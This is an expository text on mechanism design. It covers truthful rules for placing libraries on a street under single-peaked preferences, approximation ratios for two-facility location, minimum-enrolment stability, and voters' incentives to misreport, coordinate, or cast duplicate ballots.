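A town is choosing where to build libraries on a long street. Each resident uses the library she likes best and is indifferent to the rest, so voters again have unit demand, but now their preferences are restricted by the order of sites along the street. A resident of block 10 might prefer a library at block 8 to one at block 13, or the reverse, but she won't prefer block 5 to block 8. Her preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning she has a favorite location, her *peak*, and on each side of it she likes locations less the further away they are. With g sites in a row, only 2^(g−1) of the g! strict rankings are single-peaked. For three sites, these are the four rankings that don't put the middle site last.

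The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies under this restriction. Simple truthful rules exist for one or two libraries, but it's harder to find one when every library needs a minimum number of users.

### One library and some fixed votes

Suppose five residents live at blocks 0, 10, 10, 10 and 19, and each wants a library as close to home as possible. If the town builds one library at the average of the reported addresses, and everyone reports truthfully, it goes to block 9.8. The resident of block 19 can move it to block 14 by claiming to live at block 40. If the town uses the median instead, the library goes to block 10, and she can't move it by lying about her address.

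In 1980 Hervé Moulin described a family of truthful rules in which the town adds n + 1 fixed votes, chosen in advance, to the n reported peaks and builds at the median of all 2n + 1 numbers. With five residents there are six fixed votes. Placing three at each end of the street gives the median of the reports, and placing five at the west end and one at the east end gives the lowest report. If all six are at block 12, the library goes to block 12 whatever anyone reports.

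To see why these rules are strategyproof, suppose the median lies east of a resident's peak. If she instead reports another point at or west of the median, the median stays where it is. If she reports a point east of the median, the median either stays or moves further east, away from her peak. The same argument applies when the median lies west of her peak, and if the median is at her peak, she has nothing to gain.

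Moulin proved that no other anonymous rule is truthful for all single-peaked preferences, assuming the rule uses only the peaks. Later authors showed that he didn't need this assumption, as Lu, Luo and Zhang (2024) recount in *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line*. If the street has only two sites, the fixed votes can be split between them in n + 2 ways, which gives exactly the quota majority methods.

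The ordinary median also minimises the total distance that residents walk, because any other location is further from at least half of the residents and closer to at most half (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2009, *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*).

Medians depend on preferences having a peak. If the town is placing a landfill, each resident has a worst point and prefers sites further from it. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, note that a truthful rule that respects unanimous wishes can then place the landfill only at one of the two ends of the street.

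### Two libraries at the outermost peaks

Procaccia and Tennenholtz consider building two libraries, one at the lowest reported peak and one at the highest, which are blocks 0 and 19 in the example. This *two-extremes rule* is anonymous because it doesn't matter who made the lowest and highest reports.

It is also strategyproof. The residents of blocks 0 and 19 have a library at home. Each of the others lives between two reported peaks that she doesn't control. Reporting a different point between them changes nothing, while reporting a point beyond them moves one library further away from her and leaves the other where it is. For example, a resident of block 10 could claim to live at block 30, but then her nearest library would be ten blocks away instead of nine.

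The town might prefer the two locations that minimise total walking distance. In the example these are blocks 0 and 10, and only the resident of block 19 has to walk, a distance of nine blocks. But if she claims to live at block 21, the reported total for blocks 0 and 10 rises to 11, while the total for blocks 10 and 21 is 10. The town therefore builds at blocks 10 and 21, and she walks two blocks instead of nine.

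Procaccia and Tennenholtz explain why the best plan can give residents a reason to lie. The plan splits the residents into a western and an eastern group and builds at the median of each. If the groups were fixed, no resident could gain by lying, but residents can change the groups by misreporting.

### Double median rules

*Strategy-proof rules for two public goods* (Heo, 2013) generalises Moulin's construction to two libraries. A *double median rule* has two sets of n + 1 fixed votes. The town builds one library at the median of the peaks and the first set, and the other at the median of the peaks and the second set. The two-extremes rule is one example, and building at the second-lowest and second-highest peaks is another.

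All these rules are truthful, for the same reason as with one library. A voter's false report either leaves each median where it is or moves it further from her on the side where it already was, so neither library gets better for her. This argument works for any number of libraries.

Heo proves that the double median rules are exactly the rules that satisfy continuity, anonymity, strategyproofness and "users only". Continuity means that a small change in preferences can't make a library's location jump. "Users only" makes each library's location depend on the people who use it. Roughly, if a resident uses the western library both before and after she changes her report, the change shouldn't move the eastern one.

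Lu and colleagues give an example of a truthful rule that fails this last test. The town builds one library at a particular resident's reported home and decides where to put the other by any formula that uses only her report. She always has a library at home, and nobody else's report matters. But she can move a library that she never uses. (The rule isn't anonymous either.)

### Solidarity between residents

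In *Locating libraries on a street*, Miyagawa (2001) studies the same two-library problem but requires efficiency and solidarity instead of truthfulness. His solidarity axiom, *replacement-domination*, requires that when one resident's preferences change, either none of the others loses or none of them gains.

The two-extremes rule violates this axiom. If the resident of block 0 moves to block 30, the libraries move from blocks 0 and 19 to blocks 10 and 30. The residents of block 10 gain a library on their block, but the resident of block 19 loses hers.

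Ehlers (2001) reports in *Multiple Public Goods and Lexicographic Preferences* that only two efficient rules satisfy the axiom when there are at least four residents. The *left-peaks rule* builds at the two lowest distinct peaks, and the *right-peaks rule* builds at the two highest. In the example, the left-peaks rule chooses blocks 0 and 10. After the same move, it chooses blocks 10 and 19, which helps the resident of block 19 and hurts nobody. But this solidarity can disadvantage people at the other end of the street. If a hundred people moved to block 100 in the original example, the left-peaks rule would still build at blocks 0 and 10.

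The left-peaks rule is also anonymous and strategyproof. A resident whose peak isn't chosen lives east of both libraries, and a false report can only leave the nearer one in place or move it west. But the rule isn't a double median rule, because it isn't continuous. As the resident of block 0 moves towards block 10, her library moves with her, but when she arrives, the other library jumps from block 10 to block 19.

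Ehlers shows how much this result depends on unit demand. He considers readers who sometimes need a second library because the first doesn't have the book they want. They compare plans by the library they prefer in each and use the other one to break ties. The left-peaks rule then violates replacement-domination, but a large family of other efficient rules satisfies it.

### How much extra walking truthfulness costs

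Procaccia and Tennenholtz measure the loss from requiring truthfulness by an *approximation ratio*, the largest possible ratio of the total distance under a rule to the smallest possible total. In the example, three residents each walk nine blocks under the two-extremes rule, for a total of 27. The best plan totals nine blocks, so the ratio is 3.

With n residents, the ratio for this rule is never more than n − 2. Under the best plan, an inner resident (one who isn't at either end) uses, say, the western library. The westernmost resident uses it too, so their two walks add up to at least the distance between their homes. The two-extremes rule puts a library at the westernmost home, so the inner resident walks at most that distance, which is no more than the whole town's total under the best plan. There are n − 2 inner residents, and the other two don't walk at all.

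Fotakis and Tzamos proved that no truthful rule without randomness can guarantee a lower ratio, as Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) recount in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*. They also proved that, for at least five residents, such a rule with a finite ratio must either be the two-extremes rule or have a dictator, whose home always gets a library. The two-extremes rule is therefore the only anonymous option. A rule that builds at the second-lowest and second-highest peaks can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. If one resident lives at block 0 and four live at block 10, it puts both libraries at block 10, although putting one at each block would mean that nobody has to walk.

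A fixed list of permitted sites doesn't improve the guarantee. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020) adapts the two-extremes rule by choosing the permitted site closest to each outermost resident, and notes that the lower bound of n − 2 still holds. Chan and colleagues report that, for three or more libraries, no anonymous truthful rule without randomness has a finite ratio, even with three libraries and four residents on a line.

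Randomness helps a great deal when there are two libraries and residents care about their expected distance. The *Proportional mechanism* builds one library at the home of a randomly chosen resident and the other at the home of a second resident, drawn with probability proportional to her distance from the first. Its ratio is 4 for any number of residents. This was the best known ratio from 2010 until *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, 2026) lowered it to 11/3.

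Their new ingredient, the *Global Pair mechanism*, draws two residents together, with probability proportional to the distance between them. Its ratio is also 4, but it does badly in different towns. Ma and Peng use a number h between 0 and 1 that is small when residents live close to their libraries under the best plan, relative to the distance between the libraries. The ratio is at most 4 − h/2 for the Proportional mechanism and at most 3 + h for Global Pair. Using the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 cancels h:

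(2/3)(4 − h/2) + (1/3)(3 + h) = 11/3.

For the five residents, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Libraries | Total distance | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance | 0 and 10 | 9 | no |
| Two extremes | 0 and 19 | 27 | yes |
| Second-lowest and second-highest peaks | both at 10 | 19 | yes |
| Left peaks | 0 and 10 | 9 | yes |
| Proportional mechanism | random | 12.3 on average | yes |
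| Ma and Peng's mixture | random | 12.8 on average | yes |

The left-peaks rule does well here only because the crowded block happens to have the second-lowest peak. The mixture does slightly worse than the Proportional mechanism in this town because its advantage is in the worst case.

Ma and Peng also show that no truthful rule, even a random one, can guarantee a ratio below (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. In their proof, one member of a group living at the midpoint of the street claims to live far away. Under a truthful rule, this lie can't shorten the expected walk from the midpoint. Everyone else in the group has the same walk, so removing one person's incentive to lie affects the whole group's walk. The best possible ratio is therefore between 1.207 and 3.667.

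To reduce the ratio, *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2025) relaxes truthfulness to let people gain from lying, but only by a limited factor. The ratio still has to grow with n unless the libraries can also be placed off the street. Lu and colleagues instead consider a town that has a forecast of where people live. They show that no truthful rule without randomness can both achieve a ratio that grows more slowly than n when the forecast is right and keep the ratio finite when it is wrong.

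### Libraries that need enough users

These comparisons allow a library to have a single user, as the library at block 0 does under the two-extremes rule. If each library must have at least two users, the menu {0, 19} isn't t-feasible.

The median is much better in this respect. Suppose again that n = u = 2t − 1, the case used to prove that no truthful rule is stable for three or more goods, but that the goods are now sites along a line and rankings are complete and single-peaked. If the town builds only at the median peak, all 2t − 1 voters use that library. A rival site to the east attracts only voters with peaks east of the median, and there are at most t − 1 of them. The same is true to the west, so the menu is stable. The rule is also truthful and anonymous. The impossibility proof no longer applies because it uses rankings that aren't single-peaked. With three sites, one of these is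 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2, which completed the circle of majorities.

One library at the median is stable whenever u ≥ t and n is between t and 2u − 1, but it may not be when n is larger. For example, if 2u voters are split evenly between the two ends of the street, a single library leaves a lobby of u voters. If n is between 2u and 3u − 1, the town can build libraries at the uth-lowest and uth-highest peaks. If these peaks differ, each library has at least u users, because the voters with peaks at or beyond it prefer it to the other. Fewer than u voters have peaks west of the western library, fewer than u have peaks east of the eastern one, and at most n − 2u ≤ u − 1 have peaks in between, so no lobby can reach u voters. This is a double median rule, so it is truthful.

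With 3u voters, a lobby of u voters can form between the two libraries. A third library there might satisfy the lobby, but it can lose users to the other two, so placing it at another fixed rank among the voters' peaks doesn't guarantee it enough users.

Stable menus exist, but the difficulty is choosing one truthfully. Greenberg and Weber (1985), in *Multiparty Equilibria under Proportional Representation*, prove an equivalent existence result for elections in which candidates choose positions and a seat requires m votes. Some set of winners always exists in which each has at least m votes and no newcomer could get m. For menus, this is stability with t = u = m.

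### A truthful rule for any number of voters

If the town has a fixed list of at least three sites, numbered 1 to g from west to east, it can combine the outermost libraries with the rule for large groups that drops sets of goods with too few first choices. Neither this combination nor the limit proved below for four sites appears in Fish and colleagues' paper. As before, F(D) is the number of voters whose first choice is in the set D.

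1. If there are fewer than t voters, build nothing.
2. If there are between t and 2t − 2, build only at the median peak, or the lower of the two middle peaks if n is even.
3. If there are at least 2t − 1, build at the tth-lowest peak, W, and the tth-highest peak, E. Among the sites strictly between them, drop every site that belongs to a set D with F(D) ≤ 2^(|D|−1) · (t − 1), and build at the rest.

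With four sites, step 3 is simple. If only one site lies between W and E, the town builds there when at least t voters rank it first. If two sites do, the town builds at neither when they have at most 2(t − 1) first choices in total, and otherwise builds at each one that has at least t.

The menu is stable if u is at least 2^(g−3) · (t − 1) + 1. In the first two steps, no lobby has more than t − 1 members. In step 3, at least t voters have peaks at W or west of it, and all of them use W. Likewise, at least t voters have peaks at E or east of it, and all of them use E. Every library in between has at least t first choices. Fewer than t voters have peaks west of W, and only they would lobby for a site there. The same holds east of E. Only voters whose favourite the rule has dropped can lobby for a site between W and E. At most g − 2 sites lie between W and E, so there are at most 2^(g−3) ·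 (t − 1) such voters.

The rule is also truthful. No ballot can affect the outcome in step 1, and step 2 uses a median. In step 3, there are three kinds of voter to check:

- A voter whose peak is west of W uses W. A false ballot can only leave W in place or move it east, and every other library is further east. The same argument applies to a voter whose peak is east of E.
- A voter whose favourite site has a library can't do better.
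- If the rule has dropped a voter's favourite, no false ballot of hers can add first choices to the dropped set, so the rule drops the whole set again. She may be able to move W further west or E further east, but this brings in only sites that she likes no more than the original W or E.

This rule fixes the failure of monotonicity in an earlier example, where t was 3 and the six students' first choices were 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. There, the last student could get course 2 by lying. If the courses lie on a line in numerical order, the third-lowest peak is 1 and the third-highest is 2. The department runs both courses when everyone votes honestly, so the last student has no need to lie.

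With t = 11, the single-peaked rule compares with the one for unrestricted rankings as follows:

| Goods | Lowest u on a line | Lowest u for unrestricted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 21 | 41 |
| 5 | 41 | 81 |
| 6 | 81 | 161 |

The rule on a line also works for any number of voters, while the other rule needs many voters. For three sites it needs only u ≥ t, and with a lower u a stable menu may not exist. For four sites it needs u ≥ 2t − 1, and with a lower u no truthful stable rule works for every number of voters.

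To prove this, suppose u is between t and 2t − 2. Let u voters report 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 and another u report 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1, so the town must build at both ends. Then add two groups of t − 1 voters each, one with the ranking 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 and the other with 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 1. The town can't build at both middle sites, because each would have only t − 1 users. It must build at one of them, because otherwise all 2t − 2 voters in these groups would lobby for site 2. It therefore builds at exactly one, say site 3.

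Suppose the voters who like site 2 best change their ballots to 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 4, one at a time. After each change, the town must still build at exactly one middle site, for the same reasons. But once all t − 1 have changed, a library at site 3 would have only t − 1 users, so the town must build at site 2. One of the changes must therefore have moved the library from site 3 to site 2, and the voter who made that change would gain from it if her original ballot was honest. If the town had started with site 2, the same argument, with the sites in reverse order, would apply to the other group.

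This proof doesn't use anonymity, so giving some voters more say wouldn't help. It also covers more than four sites, since we can add sites at the eastern end that everyone ranks last. A truthful rule for five or more sites therefore needs u to be at least 2t − 1, but the rule above needs 4t − 3 for five sites and 8t − 7 for six. It is still an open question whether a better rule could close this gap.

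## What does strategyproofness leave unprotected?

Strategyproofness covers only a voter who acts alone with one ballot, but voters also make deals, vote twice, follow the crowd and misread the instructions. Fish and colleagues' majority-based rule for two courses is simple enough to test against all of these. With ten students and a minimum of four per course, a course runs exactly when at least four students vote for it.

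### Groups that vote together

No group of students can misreport in a way that makes every member better off. To prove this, suppose a group could. Each member must have missed her favourite course under the honest ballots, so only one course ran, and all the members prefer the other. They can lie only by taking votes away from the course they want, which already had too few, so it still doesn't run and nobody gains. This holds for any number of students and any t.

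Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, also count a group manipulation only if every member gains, although some members may still vote honestly. They note that when voters choose one point on a line and have single-peaked preferences, no group can manipulate a strategyproof rule in this way.

The two-course rule fails a slightly stronger requirement, that no group can misreport its preferences to help some members without hurting any. Suppose seven students prefer course 1 and three prefer course 2, so only course 1 runs. If one of the seven votes for course 2 to help her three friends who prefer it, the count becomes six to four and both courses run. Her friends get their favourite, and she still takes course 1. The department is worse off, because it now runs a course that got four votes but has only three students.

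She had no reason to refuse, because an honest ballot would have been no better for her.

Favours like this need at least 2t students. With fewer, the rule never selects both courses, so any change that helps the supporters of one course hurts the supporters of the other. With at least 2t students and u = t, stability determines the menu both before and after the favour, so no other stable rule can prevent it. A department that could ignore lobbies of five could run a single course, chosen by majority vote among its ten students. That would end the favours, but up to five students would not get their favourite.

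Voting by quota doesn't meet even the weaker demand. In an earlier example, each of three voters valued her own good at +3 and the other two at −1, and majority voting chose nothing. Voters 1 and 2 can each agree to submit {A, B}. Both goods then pass, so voters 1 and 2 gain 2 each and voter 3 loses 2.

But voter 1 can gain by breaking such a deal. If she submits only {A}, then A still has two supporters and B has one, so she gets 3 instead of 2. Under any strategyproof rule, a voter who trades votes never does worse by going back to her honest ballot, whatever the others do. With secret ballots, the two voters would have to trust each other. The student who did her friends a favour, by contrast, had nothing to gain by breaking her promise.

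### Invented voters

When the count is seven against three, a supporter of course 2 can also open the course alone by using a second email address to cast a fake ballot, which makes the count seven against four. Fake ballots work in very small groups too. Three students can't fill a course that needs four, but if one of them votes twice, the department counts four students and runs a course.

When t is at least 2, no stable mechanism for groups of every size can prevent a student from gaining by submitting extra ballots. If she is the only student and votes once, the department must offer nothing, because one student can't fill a course. If she submits u identical ballots, it must run her favourite course, because any menu without that course would face a lobby of u. This holds for any number of courses, so a department that relies on ballots to predict enrolment has to check who is voting.

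Abstaining, by contrast, never helps a student under the two-course rule, because an extra vote for a course makes every condition for running it easier to meet. Abstaining can only make her favourite less likely to run, or leave the group too small for any course.

Two kinds of quota remain possible under voting by quota. Suppose a bill's quota with n voters is q, where 1 < q < n.

- If q − 1 voters support the bill, one of them could submit her ballot twice. To stop her from gaining, the quota for n + 1 voters must be at least q + 1.
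- If exactly q voters support it, someone opposes it, and she could submit her ballot twice. To stop her from gaining, the quota for n + 1 voters must be at most q.

According to *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, when preferences are separable and every set of goods is possible, a strategyproof rule withstands duplicate ballots exactly when each good needs either a single vote or everyone's vote, and that requirement stays the same for any number of voters. Any one voter can therefore pass a good in the first case or block it in the second.

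That paper also considers rules that need not be strategyproof but never reward a voter for duplicating her ballot or staying at home. With strict preferences, the result under such a rule can depend on which ballots are cast, but not on how many people cast each one. If a second copy of a ballot improved the result for people with those preferences, one of them would gain by submitting a copy. If it made the result worse for them, a second voter with the same preferences would do better to stay at home.

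One rule of this kind passes a good if it appears in more than half of the *different* sets that voters submit. Suppose ninety voters submit the empty set, one submits {A} and one submits {A, B}. A passes because two of the three different ballots include it. The rule also prevents a voter from gaining by submitting exact copies of her ballot under other names, but not from gaining by submitting different ballots. If ninety voters want nothing and one wants A, she can get it by submitting {A} under her own name and {A, B} under another.

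Without separability, even this limited protection breaks down. Take the voter from an earlier section who wants a bridge (A) and the road to it (B), but would rather have neither than only one:

{A, B} ≻ ∅ ≻ {A} ≻ {B}.

Suppose a voter wants a bridge (A) and a road (B) together, but would rather have neither than the bridge alone. The other ballots are ∅ and {A}. If she doesn't vote, A appears in only one of two ballots and nothing passes. If she submits {A, B}, A appears in two of three ballots and B in one, so the group builds only the bridge and she is worse off than if she hadn't voted.

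The paper proves that any non-separable preference causes such a problem for at least one rule that works on separable preferences. When voters may have any strict preferences over sets, no rule withstands both duplicate ballots and abstention if it uses only each voter's favourite set, treats the goods alike and allows every set to win.

### Everyone follows the crowd

Now suppose all ten students prefer course 2, but they believe a rumour that only course 1 can fill. They all vote for course 1, and it runs alone. If one of them votes honestly instead, the count is nine to one and course 1 still runs alone. No student can improve her result by changing only her own ballot, so the ten false ballots form a *Nash equilibrium*, even though every student gets her second choice.

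The same is true if one or two of the ten vote honestly, so the students are stuck in this way in 56 of the 1,024 ways to fill in the ballots. But with three honest votes, a fourth student can open course 2 by voting for it.

Voting honestly never leaves a student worse off here, and it gets her the course she wants if exactly three others also vote for it. She therefore has a good reason to vote honestly if she has any doubt about how the others will vote. But if she is sure that they will all follow the rumour, she has no reason to prefer either ballot.

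A different stable mechanism wouldn't help. Suppose t is at least 2, there are more than u students, and all but one rank course 1 first. Course 1 must run, because otherwise at least u students would lobby for it. No other course can run alongside it, because only one student would use it. One honest student therefore can't change the menu, regardless of the number of courses or how the mechanism chooses among stable menus.

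### Seeing that honesty is best

A student may also lie because she doesn't realise that honesty is safe. To check that an honest ballot is best under the two-course rule, she has to compare her two possible ballots for every way the other nine might vote. In 2015, Shengwu Li proposed a stricter condition that makes this comparison easier. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) studies which rules can meet it.

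A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, whenever a voter has to act, the worst result she could still get by following it is at least as good as the best she could get by departing from it. A rule is *obviously strategyproof* if some way of questioning the voters, perhaps one after another, makes honesty obviously dominant for all of them.

Bade and Gonczarowski illustrate the difference between dominant and obviously dominant strategies with an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 4 to a bidder. If she submits a sealed bid of 4, she may lose and gain nothing. If she bids 6 and everyone else bids 0, she gains 4. Bidding 4 is therefore not obviously dominant, although it is dominant. Now suppose a clock raises the price instead and bidders drop out. At a price of 3, dropping out gives her 0, and staying in until the price reaches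 4 gives her at least 0. She can see that she should stay in without thinking about what the others will do.

The two-course rule fails this test, whatever order the department asks the ten students in. Suppose the first student whose answer makes a difference prefers course 2. If she says so, the others may all vote for course 1, which then runs alone. If she lies, the others may all vote for course 2, and she gets her favourite. The rule fails because her best result from lying is better than her worst result from honesty. It fails in the same way for any group of at least three students that is large enough to fill a course, unless t is 1.

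For a vote between two options, Bade and Gonczarowski find that simple majority also fails, and that unanimity is the only supermajority rule that passes. Suppose a group adopts a proposal only if everyone agrees, and asks each member in turn whether she wants to block it. A member who opposes the proposal can be certain of stopping it by blocking it. A member who favours it loses nothing by letting it through, since blocking it would guarantee its rejection.

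Honest voting can stop being obviously dominant with just two bills, if the group holds one unanimous vote after the other and a voter considers both together. Suppose she likes both bills. If she supports the first, the worst outcome is that both fail. If she blocks it, the best outcome is that the second passes. She prefers the second bill to nothing, so honesty on the first vote isn't obviously dominant, although blocking the first bill can't help the second. Bade and Gonczarowski find the same problem when someone bids for a bottle of wine and then for a violin.

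On a line, the median rule also fails the test. Among rules that always pick the kth-lowest peak, only those that pick the lowest or the highest pass. More generally, the efficient rules that pass let one voter choose freely within a central range but require other voters' approval for anything more extreme.

In *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024) propose conditions between ordinary and obvious strategyproofness. They divide the voters into groups. Each voter takes the behaviour of her own group as given, perhaps because its members have talked beforehand, and considers the best and worst the other voters might do. Putting everyone in one group gives ordinary strategyproofness, and putting each voter in her own group gives obvious strategyproofness.

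We can now ask how much uncertainty the two-course rule can tolerate. Suppose nine students vote first as one group, and the tenth votes after seeing the count. If one of the nine prefers course 1 and s of the other eight vote for it, an honest ballot gives the course at least s + 1 votes and a false one gives it at most s + 1, so honesty passes the test. Honesty is also clearly best for the tenth student, who knows the count.

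If two students vote last instead of one, honesty is no longer the obvious choice. A student in the group of eight may know that two of the others will vote for course 1. Her honest vote could leave it with three votes if neither of the last two supports it, while a lie could leave it with four if both do. Even in a group this small, honesty is obvious only if almost every student can predict how almost all the others will vote.

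### When preferences aren't separable

Voting by quota is strategyproof only when preferences are separable, so it matters how easily voters with non-separable preferences can exploit it. Suppose the bridge and the road each need everyone's vote. If the voter who wants both submits her honest ballot, {A, B}, she may get the road without the bridge, her worst result. If she submits ∅, she will certainly get neither. She can see that ∅ rules out her worst result without knowing the other ballots.

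An *obvious manipulation* is a lie that improves either the worst or the best result a voter could get. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) gives a test for such lies when voters may have any preferences. Under voting by quota with n voters, no voter has an obvious manipulation if and only if every quota is from 2 to n − 1. For example, under majority voting with three voters, any two can bring about any set whatever the third submits, so the third voter's best and worst possible results are the same for every ballot.

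Submitting ∅ under unanimity can still hurt her, because if the others want both goods, she loses her favourite set. Yoshimura's formula for safe lies, those that might help and can't hurt, implies that a voter who knows no other ballots never has one under any quota rule. But under unanimity, seeing one other ballot can be enough to make a lie safe. If that ballot leaves out the bridge, the bridge won't pass, so submitting ∅ can't hurt her and might spare her a road that leads nowhere.

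A voting rule that gives voters few opportunities to gain by lying can still let them lie safely. Yoshimura considers a rule that keeps the status quo unless all voters name the same alternative. With at least three alternatives and more voters than alternatives, no other anonymous rule that uses only first choices and lets every alternative win has fewer sets of preferences at which someone can gain by lying. But suppose a voter sees a single ballot for an alternative that isn't her favourite but that she prefers to the status quo. She knows that her favourite has lost, so she can safely name that alternative instead.

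Suppose there are at least three alternatives, and an anonymous rule uses only first choices, elects any alternative that every voter puts first, and never drops a winner because a voter switches to it. Yoshimura proves that ⌈n/2⌉ known ballots are then enough to make a safe lie possible in some situation. This limits what such a rule can achieve, and a rule reaches the limit if it also always elects an alternative that more than half of the voters put first.

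Groups can have obvious manipulations as well. Suppose that three voters decide by majority whether to build a swimming pool in the north (A) and another in the south (B), and two of them have these rankings:

- Voter 1: {A} ≻ {A, B} ≻ {B} ≻ ∅
- Voter 2: {B} ≻ {A, B} ≻ {A} ≻ ∅

If the first two voters are honest, the third can leave them with no pool, which is their worst result. They can rule this out without knowing her ballot by both submitting {A, B}, which guarantees them both pools.

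Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that under voting by quota, groups have no obvious manipulation as long as they have at most min(q − 1, n − q) members, where q is the quota that makes this number smallest. That is exactly one less than Yoshimura's number of known ballots. Both depend on the smallest group that can force a good onto the menu or keep it off. For 101 voters, the extreme quotas compare with majority voting as follows:

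| Test | Every quota is 1 or 101 | Every quota is 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Can duplicate ballots help, if preferences are separable? | no | yes |
| Is honesty obviously dominant in a vote on one good? | yes | no |
| Smallest group with an obvious manipulation, if voters may have any preferences | 1 voter | 51 voters |
| Known ballots that can make a lie safe, if voters may have any preferences | 1 | 51 |

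This reversal occurs because an extreme quota lets each voter decide the outcome for a good by herself. Voters with separable preferences can then easily see that honesty is best, and duplicate ballots add nothing. But a voter who cares about combinations of goods can use the same power to rule out the ones she dislikes. The better quota therefore depends on whether fake accounts or linked projects are the bigger worry.

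When voters choose a single winner from three or more options and may rank them in any order, few rules protect against obvious manipulation by groups of every size. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that among rules that use only first choices and let every option win, only dictatorships do so. With three or more voters, rules that always elect a majority's first choice don't either, apart from some rules for exactly four voters and three options, such as the Borda count.

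### What people do

Experiments suggest that people don't always play a dominant strategy, and that the way a mechanism collects their preferences affects whether they do. Bade and Gonczarowski cite a 1987 study by Kagel and colleagues of the two auctions described above. Staying in until the price reaches one's own value is equivalent to bidding that value in a sealed envelope, but people seem to recognise the best strategy more easily when they can watch the price rise.

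*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) tested the problem of bad equilibria by comparing two strategyproof mechanisms in the laboratory. One had many Nash equilibria, including some in which people didn't play their dominant strategies, and the other had only one. Participants played their dominant strategies more often in the mechanism with one equilibrium. Both mechanisms used payments, so the results don't measure how often students would vote honestly on a menu of courses, but they suggest that a crowd could vote for the wrong course in practice.
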